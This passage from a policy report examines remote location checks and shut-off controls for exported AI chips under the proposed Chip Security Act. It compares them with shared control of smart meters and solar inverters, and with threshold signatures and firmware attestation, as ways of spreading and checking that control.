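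The requirement would cover data centre chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not apply to chips in the United States. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, or waive them if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met. A waiver would require 30 days' notice to Congress and a detailed quantitative justification.

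Commerce could choose between several kinds of check:

| Option in the June text | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits or inventories | The chips were there on the day of the visit | Visits are "periodic", not necessarily random |
| Statements by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another approved body | Somebody reliable accounts for every chip | Depends on who is vouching and how closely they control the chips |
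| Timed signals to a trusted server | The chip is within a certain distance | Does not identify the user |
| Another method that Commerce accepts | No illegal diversion, with "significant confidence" | The text leaves the method open |

In the bill, an "attestation" is a company's assurance about its own inventory, which has little in common with cryptographic attestation. A company headquartered in the United States must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips until their disposal.

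Rehman's main objection to the audits is that announcing a visit in advance gives the operator time to hide the evidence. A single visit also proves little, as when a smuggler fooled inspectors in Malaysia before shipping the chips to China. Timed signals would have helped there, because the chips would soon have stopped responding from Malaysia. The Commerce Department could require both audits and timed signals.

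The text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. This fits existing technology, since Fleet Intelligence and the proposed timing methods need only software or firmware.

### Where the bill stands

The act is moving through Congress as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the bill, and Beijing denounced the chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

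Politico called Tim Scott's approval on 3 December "a significant endorsement", according to Political Wire. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures and expected to release the full package within days, according to Faisal, citing Bloomberg. The final text was not yet public on 4 December.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the current bill, though its wording may differ from the June text. It could still be removed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from a defence bill.

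### Can it be done?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America.

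Foster has an obvious interest in the answer, but other evidence supports him. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia has publicly acknowledged that a system to transmit limited telemetry, including location, would be technically feasible. James Petrie, who proposed the licensing scheme with thousands of security blocks, used to be a firmware engineer at Intel. He told AI Frontiers that he did not think location checks would be much work for Nvidia, because the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate. IAPS thought the whole job could take as little as six months.

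Industry groups want more testing before any law takes effect. In July 2025 they asked for a comprehensive review of technical feasibility, and they have argued that the technology needs validation "at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because companies that oppose deployment then cite the lack of it as evidence against the technology. Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds may resolve this by providing the large trial the industry wanted.

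Much of the disagreement arises because "feasible" can mean either that location software works for honest operators or that it catches smugglers. An honest operator can install software that reports where its chips are, and Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nobody has shown that such software would catch a capable smuggler who was trying to falsify its reports. According to Voltgrid News, an opponent with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

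Commerce could still carry out the act if signal timing proved unreliable. The June text requires it to rely on techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, and on-site inventories plainly are. Using audits or company statements could likewise address the complaint that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning that they have no connection to outside networks.

The security objection is harder to dismiss. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the same chips go to customers in the United States and allied countries, including governments and armed forces. Anyone who found a flaw in the location-checking mechanism could learn where those chips are. Exempting chips inside the United States from the rule would help only if their firmware omitted or disabled the mechanism.

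Location checks could hurt or help American chip sales. Foreign governments that distrust a tracked American chip might turn to Huawei, although Transformer notes that Huawei remains far behind in quality and scale. Supporters say the checks would let Washington export more, because officials now restrict whole regions when they cannot tell who is smuggling. A 2025 text before the U.S. Congress also raised the possibility of larger shipments to more partners. But the June text only requires the Secretary to include any recommendations for looser controls in a report, so buyers would be subject to the checks with no guarantee of more chips.

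### A wider purpose for the same channel

Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as carrying only reports, unlike an inverter's cloud connection. Someone who broke into Fleet Intelligence could still learn how many GPUs a company had and how heavily it used them. That information might be valuable, because patterns of power use can reveal when a company is training a model.

A false report also does less immediate harm than a false command, because an official has to read the report and decide what to do before a company loses anything. The June text would take into account how long companies reasonably need to repair a failed check before they must report it to BIS. The owners of the Deye inverters had no such time between the error message and the loss of power.

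But people have found new uses for communication channels already built into energy equipment. Enphase used its monitoring link to change the settings of microinverters across Hawaii. Battery makers collected data to catch faults, but once investigators also required the data, some owners could no longer cut the connection.

Fleet Intelligence resembles the battery case more closely. Nvidia has not announced any change to the data the agent collects, but a government agency now wants some of it, and neoclouds outside the United States can no longer decline. They also have to send more than a location check requires. A timing server needs only a chip's identity and the delay of its reply, but Fleet Intelligence also collects power use, errors and workload levels. Nvidia could limit the intrusion by giving auditors a separate record of only each chip's identity and location.

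The scope of the Chip Security Act could also widen. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund assured critics that location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. However, the June text allows the Secretary to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and to require anyone involved in making, selling or guarding the chips to supply the information. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future AI treaty, which may be a good use but goes well beyond catching smugglers.

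The Action Fund also says that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it relies on states only that nothing in the act may be construed to direct the Secretary to require one. It does not prohibit the Secretary from doing so. The original Senate bill would have had officials study "methods to modify the functionality" of chips, which is close to remote control. The June text drops that phrase but lets the Secretary study any appropriate method of preventing "unauthorized use", and later require improved mechanisms. A court might well reject a kill switch introduced this way, but an explicit ban would protect opponents better.

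The agent cannot change a machine's settings today, but a software update could add that ability without any new law. In December 2025, an operator who disliked an update could have removed the agent. A neocloud that has to run the agent will need another way to refuse an update, and Nvidia's announcement set no terms for updates.

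## Who is trusted to hold the control

In 2010 Britain planned to replace its 47 million gas and electricity meters with smart meters that energy companies could switch off remotely. Anderson and Fuloria (2010), in *Who Controls the off Switch?*, warned that such meters would give a country's enemies a new way to attack it. They could target the commands, software updates and cryptographic keys that controlled the meters, instead of power stations or transmission lines, which were increasingly well defended.

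Energy companies wanted the switch for a more ordinary reason, which was to deal with customers who stopped paying. Without smart meters, a company had to get a court order and send a team to fit a prepayment meter. With a smart meter, it could make the change from its office. *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a post announcing the paper on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, doubted that the government should accept this argument. The old procedure was slow and expensive, but it required a court's approval and limited how many homes anyone could cut off in a day.

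The two researchers suggested replacing these accidental safeguards with deliberate ones, including a local override and shared control, according to The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins* (2010).

*Smart meter security*, a later survey by Anderson and Fuloria, looked at what each party stood to gain. Governments wanted households to use less energy, but the retailers who would run the meters in most countries earned more when households used more. Such interests had already clashed badly in South Africa, which had 4 million prepayment customers. Customers tried to cheat the meters, and sales staff tried to cheat the bookkeeping system. One fault that gave customers free credit forced the replacement of 55,000 meters. The survey's lesson was that "none of the principals could be entirely trusted".

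### Britain's answer

Britain gave its smart meter network to a licensed monopoly, the Data Communications Company (DCC). The network is separate from the public internet and carries over 40 million messages a day between energy suppliers, network operators and meters, according to DCC's *Securing energy in a digital world*. A Cabinet Office review had strongly criticised the idea of a monopoly in 2012, Computer Weekly reported. To keep control shared, the rules allow DCC to deliver commands but not to issue them.

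Smart Energy Code Company's *Service Request Processing Document*, part of the industry's rulebook, describes how a "critical" command, such as one that cuts off the supply, reaches a newer meter. The supplier sends a request to the DCC, which checks the sender's credentials, translates the request into a command and sends the command to the supplier. The supplier confirms that the command matches the request, signs it and returns it. The DCC then checks the signature and sends the command to the meter. For older meters, the DCC countersigns the supplier's request instead.

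A rogue employee at the DCC therefore cannot switch off a newer meter without a supplier's signature, and a supplier cannot reach the meter without the DCC. The maker also cannot install new firmware alone. The supplier must check the maker's signature and confirm that the firmware is on a central list of approved products, and the DCC checks the file against the list again. When a household changes supplier, another party must approve the new supplier's keys. That step needs protection because anyone who can replace the keys can take over the meter.

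The DCC also checks for unusual volumes of commands. Under Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, suppliers limit how many commands of each type they can send in a given period. If a supplier sets no limit for a critical command, the limit is zero. The DCC sets its own limits too. Smart Energy Code Company explains that the DCC holds messages above the limit in its central systems instead of sending them to the meters. If a supplier's messages exceed a limit it set itself, it has to investigate and send a signed file to release them.

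Suppose a supplier with 3 million customers sets a limit of 300 disconnections a day. Someone who stole its signing key could cut off 300 homes on the first day, which would be serious for those households but would hardly affect the grid. At that rate, cutting off a million homes would take more than nine years. Raising the limit requires a separate signed request, and if the new figure looks inconsistent with the DCC's guidance, the DCC telephones a senior officer at the supplier.

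Limits like this would also have slowed Enphase's one-day upgrade in Hawaii. For urgent changes, the British rules have a fast-track procedure that takes up to 24 hours instead of 72.

### What shared control did not prevent

The DCC checks whether a command is authentic, but it doesn't judge whether the customer deserves it. In early 2023, after press reports that contractors for British Gas had forced their way into vulnerable customers' homes to fit prepayment meters, the energy regulator Ofgem asked suppliers to suspend forced installations. Its later rules also covered remotely switching smart meters to prepayment, the industry's main intended use for the off switch. These customers needed a regulator that could judge the supplier's reasons. A second signature could not protect them, because a supplier that switched them was using its own key as intended.

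Shared approval also offers little protection when every party misses the same problem. In *Squirrels, Grid Security and a Stuffed Rudd*, Hunn imagined a rogue programmer at a meter maker hiding code that would turn off millions of meters on the same day. The British procedure ensures that each party has approved the same firmware, but they could all approve it without finding the harmful code. Volume limits would not help either, because the code would turn off the meters without a command.

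The British intelligence agency GCHQ helped design the system, according to a government statement to Parliament quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK government should endorse security of smart meters, say MPs*. Computer Weekly relayed a Financial Times report in which an unnamed official said every meter had used the same encryption key, so GCHQ stepped in and added protections. If so, the agency removed a single point of failure.

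Techdirt's *UK Government Says Smart Meters Can Definitely Be Trusted* (2016) was skeptical of the government's assurance. A bill then before Parliament would give GCHQ legal powers to hack equipment for surveillance, and Techdirt pointed out that hacking is easier for whoever designed the security. Techdirt offered no evidence that GCHQ had weakened the meters. But GCHQ had an interest in both protecting the network and being able to hack equipment, and the public could not check how it had balanced the two.

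The government has since given up part of its role. Smart Energy Code Company's *Transition of CPA Scheme ownership to SSC* describes how responsibility for certifying meters passed from GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre to an industry committee. The contract to operate the certification scheme went to a private company, CyTAL. Certification now depends less on an intelligence agency and more on the industry that uses the meters.

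Britain did not adopt the other safeguard, a local override, so a household cannot reverse a disconnection by pressing a button. Anderson and Fuloria expected that after a mass attack the government would have to let electricians bypass the disabled meters, and that replacing the meters or their keys might take a year or more.

### Germany's gateways and Australia's emergency power

Germany put the main safeguard in the home. Its smart meters communicate through a gateway, a separate device that the federal information security office (BSI) must certify. The gateway opens all outside connections itself and communicates only with parties that hold valid certificates from a system the BSI oversees. A certified administrator manages the gateway, usually on behalf of the company that runs the meter.

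The law also limits what an authorised party may do. Since January 2024, a local grid operator that expects an overload has been able to turn down newly installed heat pumps, car chargers and similar equipment, but it must leave each device at least 4.2 kilowatts. Equipment that enforces this minimum protects the household even from a grid operator with a valid certificate.

Anderson and Fuloria disliked the plan for a hardened gateway. They thought that it might be too expensive to install widely, and that strict checks on every update would stop other companies from building useful services on it. They preferred to have the meter sign its own readings, so that nobody would need to trust the gateway, and to give customers a manual override in case someone hacked it. Their worry about cost had some basis. By 2025 only a few percent of German metering points had the certified system, while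 about two-thirds of British meters were smart. Security rules were only one reason for the German delay, however.

The survey also shows how separate roles can merge. German law let customers choose an independent company to run their meter, but energy retailers bought many of these companies. The local grid operator often runs the meter too, so one corporate group may both manage the gateway and send commands through it.

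The gateway leaves another gap, because an inverter behind it can still have its own internet connection to its maker. Lithuania addressed that connection directly by restricting foreign access to larger plants.

Australia has had to give outsiders more power over solar panels. Rooftop solar is now the largest single generator in the country's two main electricity systems, according to *Common Cyber Security Requirements for DER*, a technical document from the Sydney grid company Ausgrid. On a mild, sunny day, it can supply so much of the demand that too few large power stations stay on to keep the grid stable. Several states therefore require an "emergency backstop", a way to turn rooftop systems down or off remotely.

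South Australia has required this for new systems since September 2020. The Australian Energy Market Operator, which balances the grid, tells the transmission company to keep grid demand from falling below a certain level. The transmission company passes the instruction to the local distributor, which has the solar systems turned down, partly through "relevant agents" that the owners appointed. The market operator first used this authority in March 2021, for about an hour. Victoria extended a similar requirement to new household systems in October 2024.

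The market operator decides when to use the remote control. It sells no electricity, so it has less reason to abuse that control than a company such as Deye, which had a sales territory to protect. But each company in the chain of command is supposed to carry out the operator's instruction, and no second party has to agree that there is an emergency. The equipment's owner has no say either, and has to rely on the rules and on later scrutiny of the operator's decisions.

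The backstop can also make inverter makers more powerful. Many inverters receive its instructions through their maker's cloud service, so a government that requires remote control may be requiring households to keep the connection that worries security officials.

In South Australia, a solar installation with a flexible export limit normally falls back to a low default limit, typically 1.5 kilowatts, when it loses its remote connection. The household can still use its own solar power. The rule is useful because it puts some pressure on owners to stay connected without cutting off their power.

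### Four possible holders for AI chips

These arrangements divide authority among makers, operators and governments, and the same three groups are candidates to control AI chips. The groups differ in what each could do alone and what each has to gain.

| Holder | What it could do alone | Who could stop it | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Sign firmware that limits or stops its chips | Operators who can refuse updates; courts and regulators | Sales, control over its markets, a trusted product |
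| Owner or operator | Disconnect, move or misuse the chips | The maker and governments, mainly by withholding support or future chips | Uninterrupted work, privacy, sometimes concealment |
| Government | Order companies under its jurisdiction to act | Its courts and legislature; foreign customers have little say | Security, but also leverage over rivals |
| Several key-holders | Nothing, if the rule works | Enough of the other key-holders | Different things |

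Nvidia currently holds the most control, since it signs the firmware and runs the Fleet Intelligence service. It has a good reason not to disable its chips, because it wants to sell them, and it promised not to in its "No Backdoors" statement. But Nvidia has restricted its products for commercial reasons before. In February 2021 it announced that a new graphics card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, because it wanted the cards to go to gamers. It sold separate products to miners. A few weeks later, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit.

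Unlike Deye, Nvidia announced the restriction before anyone bought the card. Still, the episode shows that a chipmaker may want to control how customers use a chip after the sale, even when no government asks it to.

A data centre's operator has the strongest reason to keep its chips working and can best see how an update affects them. If operators held all the authority, nobody could shut down their data centres from abroad. But export controls would then depend on the honesty of the companies they are meant to check, and the smuggler who fooled inspectors in Malaysia was an operator.

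The US government currently has a narrower role than Nvidia. BIS will audit records from neoclouds, but it has no key that can stop a chip. The government can still exert considerable control through the companies it regulates. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

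Whether or not Commerce had good reasons, officials used an export-control power to take models out of use for almost three weeks. Officials who could refuse chip licences would have a similar power over every model running on those chips, without needing the developer's cooperation. A licensing law would therefore have to specify which reasons justify a refusal. If it only named the agency in charge, a later government could use the same power in a trade dispute.

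### China's accusation against the H20

China has already shown how a foreign government might react to such a power. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the risks of alleged back doors in the H20 and provide supporting documents. The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. Just over two weeks earlier, Nvidia had said that the US government would let it resume sales of the chip, which had been halted in April.

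The regulator's two reasons were that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator did not publish a teardown, suspicious firmware or a record of unexplained traffic. The lawmakers' proposal was for future chips, so it is not evidence that the H20 already had a tracking function.

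Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 10 August a social media account linked to Chinese state television claimed, again without technical proof, that the H20 could be shut down remotely through a hardware back door. Later that month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the summons had surprised him and repeated the denial.

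Meanwhile, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. These were separate devices in the packaging or the servers, so they did not support the claim about the H20. But they showed that the US government was willing to track such equipment without telling the buyer.

In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Within days, other news organisations reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to pause production. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The accusation was not the only cause, since China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia said that large orders never came because of geopolitical issues and growing competition.

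The dispute closely resembles the one about Chinese inverters, with the countries reversed. In both, officials distrusted a foreign maker partly because its government might be able to give it orders, and the maker could not easily prove that its product had no hidden functions. Both accusations also helped domestic competitors.

The American accusation came from anonymous sources who named no products, but it led to a laboratory inspection. The Chinese regulator made its accusation under its own name and identified the product, the H20, but has published no inspection of it.

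An American law that openly requires a remote shut-off would make China's argument much easier to make. Its regulator would need to prove only that an American official could use the shut-off, not that a hidden back door existed. Sharing authority over the shut-off with other countries might answer that objection, but a promise from Nvidia or Washington cannot.

### A chip that answers to several parties

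The most developed proposal of this kind is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it. The first part is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025). Petrie also proposed the scheme for chip licences.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the instructions and data passing through the chip. It could prove to outsiders that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model or the data. It could also enforce the limit or require a licence.

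The designers want the rules to be updateable because nobody knows which guarantees governments will need in ten years. That makes the update process the most important part of the system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore suggests that the processor could accept only updates that the appropriate stakeholders have approved. The design would also be open source so the parties could inspect it.

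FlexHEG does not exist yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the modules conceptual and recommends pursuing simpler mechanisms in parallel, such as offline licences. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still describes FlexHEG as a proposal and argues that hardware checks would need to work alongside software safeguards and institutional oversight.

### Three signatures out of five

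The usual way to share authority over a digital device is a threshold scheme. Suppose five organisations each hold a private key, and a chip accepts a new rule only if at least three of them have signed it. The chip stores the five matching public keys and uses them to check each signature on a proposed rule. It also confirms that the signatures are for the same text and come from different organisations, then counts them. Any three of the five organisations are enough, which gives ten possible combinations.

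Such a rule guards against both misuse and deadlock, but making it stricter reduces one risk and increases the other. Imagine that in a given year each key-holder has a 5 percent chance of misusing its key or losing it to a thief, and a 10 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when it should. If these events are independent and all the misused keys serve the same purpose, the chance that at least three of the five keys are available for misuse is

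*10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012*

or about 0.12 percent. The same calculation for other rules gives:

| Signatures needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| The only key-holder's | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring signatures from three of five parties is safer than relying on a single key-holder, because no one party can misuse the control alone or block a necessary change. Requiring all five signatures would almost rule out misuse, but it would let any one party block a necessary change.

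The percentages are invented, and assuming that the organisations are independent is optimistic. If all five used the same signing software and it had a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, such a flaw would be about eight times as likely as the misuse calculated for the three-of-five scheme. Similarly, if the United States and two close allies held three of the keys, China would have little reason to regard the other two as protection.

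The effect of a deadlock also depends on the scheme. It leaves chips running if three signatures are needed to switch them off, but eventually stops every chip if three are needed to renew an operating licence. In the licensing scheme, any three key-holders could cause a shutdown by refusing to sign. Requiring four signatures would make this easier, because two refusals would be enough.

Different thresholds would make sense for different decisions. Routine renewals could need only two signatures out of five, so four parties would have to refuse before the chips stopped. A new restriction could need four signatures. The lower threshold for renewals would make it easier for a smuggler to get a licence from two corrupt or careless key-holders, but that is a smaller danger than letting two governments shut down everyone's data centres.

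Britain's volume checks would be useful here too, but they would have to be adapted. The DCC can quarantine a suspicious command before it reaches the meter, but a chip that needs a licence stops when no message arrives, so there is nothing to quarantine. The scheme would need a backup that issued short-term emergency licences if an unusual number of renewals failed at once, unless enough key-holders had agreed to the refusals in advance.

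Threshold rules already protect important systems. The key that secures the top level of the internet's domain name system is kept at two sites, and using it at either one requires at least three of seven designated people. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed one of the signing ceremonies by several days. The internet kept working because the organisers schedule ceremonies well before the old signatures expire. A chip licence that lasted three days would leave much less time to recover from such a delay.

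Countries would also have to agree on who gets a key and what happens when a government changes or leaves the agreement. A key-holder that nobody can replace may block decisions indefinitely, but a majority that can freely replace key-holders can remove any that disagree with it. Replacing a key-holder should therefore require at least as many signatures as the group's most serious decision.

Even a good threshold rule restricts only the keys it covers. If the chip maker kept an undisclosed key or left another way to change the firmware, it could bypass all five key-holders. The key-holders would have to check that the chip they were governing matched the published design.

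## How hidden functions are looked for, and what an audit can prove

An inspector can prove that an inverter contains an unlisted radio by finding it, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the equipment has no hidden functions. Another unit may be different, the tests may be unable to detect a hidden function, or the maker may add one later in an update. Each inspection method reduces only some of these doubts.

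### Taking devices apart and watching their traffic

For a teardown to be useful, inspectors need a unit, permission to open it, and a list of the parts that should be inside. They can then find parts that don't belong, as American experts reportedly did with the radios of 2025. They learn less about what a part does, because that depends largely on the firmware.

A teardown is much harder with a chip. Each security block in Petrie's proposed licensing circuits would take up about one two-millionth of an H100. To find something that small, an examiner would have to remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph the circuits and compare them with the maker's design files. This destroys the chip, so it can't be used afterwards.

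Watching network traffic leaves the device intact. Inspectors record the messages that pass between the device and the outside world, which reveals the servers it contacts and how often. If the messages are unencrypted, the inspectors can also read them. A security company used this method, among others, in Trend Micro's *Distributed Energy Generation Gateway (In)Security*, a study of the gateways that connect solar equipment to the internet. It compared products from five vendors, using data from July 2023:

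| Vendor | Where the data went | Encryption | Could the cloud service control the device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enphase | Amazon servers in the US or EU | The vendor's own method | Yes |
| Outback | Microsoft servers in Brazil | The vendor's own method | Yes |
| Phocos | The Netherlands | Standard web encryption | No |
| Sol-Ark | Alibaba servers in China | None | Unknown |
| Victron | Amazon servers in the US or EU | Standard web encryption | Yes |

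Sol-Ark's gateway raised the most security concerns, but its traffic was also the easiest to inspect. Encryption protects customers from eavesdroppers but can also stop an independent inspector from seeing what a device sends to its manufacturer.

Trend Micro's most revealing test began with a request to Sol-Ark's customer service for a firmware update. The researchers recorded the gateway downloading the update from a server in Hong Kong and found that it was for the inverter's communication firmware, not the gateway's. They would have missed this if they had only watched the gateway's routine reports. A function that stays inactive during a test produces no traffic, so the researchers could have missed others in the few days they spent on the devices.

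Chips have the same problem in an extreme form. Suppose a hidden function stopped a chip when it received one particular 128-bit message. Testers sending a billion different messages a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. They could prove the function existed if they happened to trigger it, but they could never rule it out this way.

Trend Micro found no problems in the Outback and Phocos gateways, but it had not assessed any of the vendors' cloud services. It mentions a Dutch case in which security researchers found administrator credentials for Solarman, a cloud service for solar equipment. Examining a single inverter, however thoroughly, would not have revealed these credentials, which could have let the researchers send new firmware to almost a million installations. Together the installations generated over 10 gigawatts, as much as the highest estimate of what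 an attacker would need to disrupt Europe's grid, although they were not necessarily all on one grid.

The study did not cover the inverters behind the gateways either. An authorisation check like the one Deye described could be in the inverter's firmware or on a server, so even a perfect result for the gateway would not rule one out.

### Source code and bills of materials

Inspectors who have the source code, the human-readable version of a program, can search it for every place where the device accepts a command or opens a connection. This can reveal a function that no test would have triggered. Victron publishes its source code, and Trend Micro said this allowed "a very detailed inspection".

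Even so, the main weakness in Victron's gateway was that owners could choose not to set a password, and many didn't. This had little to do with hidden code. Reading the code can reveal that the password is optional, but inspectors have to look at devices in use to learn how many owners have not set one.

Inspecting the source code also doesn't show whether the device is running the published program. To check, inspectors have to build the firmware from the source code themselves and compare the result with the firmware on the device. This works only if the maker provides everything inspectors need to produce an identical file. Even then, they may miss a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

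A bill of materials is easier to check, and the US Department of Energy planned to use such lists, along with contract terms, to improve disclosure. If somebody discovers a flaw in widely used software, a buyer with such a list can quickly find out which devices contain that software.

A software bill of materials is much less useful against a dishonest maker, because the maker writes it. It should include any software that operates a radio, but it need not include the radio itself. To catch undocumented radios, buyers would also need a list of the hardware, and someone would have to open a few units and check them against it.

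The contract terms may matter more than the list. If a contract requires a complete list of components, an unlisted radio is a breach whatever the reason. The buyer could demand a replacement without proving that anyone meant harm, which nobody has proved in the dispute over Chinese inverters. A contract could also let buyers open the equipment, which many battery contracts now forbid.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

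The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes some of these measures compulsory for connected products sold in the EU, including inverters. It also covers hardware components, so it should apply to AI accelerators. The reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, and most of the others start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

A maker must now send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe security incident has occurred. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, a final report must follow within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The maker must also inform the affected users. These duties apply to equipment already installed.

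They would probably not have applied to the AP Systems flaw, since there is no sign that anyone exploited it before the company fixed it. They are also a poor way to find a function the maker added on purpose, because they rely on the maker to report it.

The duties that start in December 2027 will give inspectors more information. Makers will have to produce a software bill of materials covering at least the components their product uses directly. For hardware, their technical files must include photographs or illustrations of the internal layout. An official who suspects that a circuit board has an extra part could compare it with the maker's picture. Makers can decide whether to show buyers the software list.

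Products will also have to record relevant internal activity, including changes to their functions, unless the user opts out. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The most promising provision for finding hidden functions covers "sweeps", in which authorities from several countries inspect the same type of product at the same time. They may buy the products under a cover identity, so the maker can't prepare special units for them. The coordinator is supposed to publish the combined results where appropriate, whereas the US Department of Energy did not publish the results of its own inspection.

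But apart from its reporting duties, the Act doesn't apply to products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. Most of the Chinese-made inverters already in Europe will therefore never need a bill of materials.

The other gap is in how the Act ranks products. A product's main function determines its category and how much outside assessment it needs, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Smart meter gateways are in the highest category and must obtain a European security certificate if a suitable scheme exists (CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*). Inverters are in neither of the higher categories, even though an inverter with its own internet connection can bypass the gateway. The European Commission can change which products are in the higher categories without a new law.

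AI accelerators could also fall into the lowest category. The Act puts microprocessors "with security-related functionalities" in a higher category, but an accelerator's main function is computation. A separate security processor, such as the one in the FlexHEG proposal, would more plausibly belong in the higher category and receive the stricter treatment.

### What a buyer can check in Fleet Intelligence

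A buyer can inspect the published source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, much as Trend Micro inspected Victron's gateway. The buyer can also test the agent. NVIDIA's instructions for it, *Usage*, describe an offline mode that writes the data to files on the operator's machine for a chosen time, such as five minutes. An operator could compare those files with the source code to see whether the agent collects anything unexpected.

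The instructions also confirm that the "compute zone" on the dashboard is an optional label that the operator enters and can change later, so an auditor should not accept it as evidence of where a chip is.

Publishing the agent's code lets the buyer inspect only the agent. The buyer still cannot see who reads the data once it reaches Nvidia's cloud service or what Nvidia combines it with, and cannot learn anything about the GPU's firmware from the agent's code.

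No technical barrier keeps the agent from changing the machine's settings either. NVIDIA has operators start it with administrator rights, which would normally let a program change them. A careful buyer would therefore have to check the code again after each update.

### Signatures and reference values

A buyer who can't read the chip's firmware can still check who approved it. When an Nvidia GPU starts, its security processor receives the first piece of firmware along with a signature, a public key and a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts the firmware, which then checks and starts the next piece.

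Changing even one character of the firmware would change the hash, and the check would fail. The signature therefore shows that the holder of the signing key approved this exact file, but it does not show what the file does.

Nvidia has authenticated its GPU firmware since the V100 and has also encrypted it in later generations. Encryption makes it harder for attackers to study the firmware for flaws, but it also prevents independent examiners from reading it without Nvidia's help.

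Attestation checks the firmware again while the chip is in use. It compares the chip's signed measurements (hashes of the loaded firmware) with reference values. NVIDIA stores these values in files called Reference Integrity Manifests. It generates the files when it builds the firmware, and it signs them itself.

The two checks catch different problems:

| What happened to the firmware | Signature check | Attestation |
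|---|---|---|
| The chip's owner altered it | Fails | Fails |
| The owner kept an old version | Passes unless Nvidia has revoked that version | Can reveal that the version is old |
| A thief signed harmful firmware with Nvidia's stolen key | Passes | Fails unless the thief can also change the reference values |
| Nvidia added a hidden function | Passes | Passes |

The last row matters most to foreign buyers. Nvidia writes the firmware, signs it, supplies the reference values and runs the service that checks chips against them. If Nvidia added an off-switch to its official firmware, every chip would still pass its daily check.

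Attestation therefore helps a regulator who worries that a data centre has tampered with its chips, but does little for a data centre that worries about Nvidia or the US government. To reassure the data centre, an independent examiner would have to read the source code, build the firmware from it and sign a separate set of reference values. The chip's measurements would then show whether it was running the version the examiner had reviewed.

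### What the H100's certificate covers

The H100 does have one certificate that required outside testing. According to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia obtain the certificate, the chip passed validation under FIPS 140-3. This is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, checks signatures and protects keys. Neighbouring numbers in *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of validations from the laboratory atsec, suggest that the certificate, number 5446, dates from late July or early August 2026.

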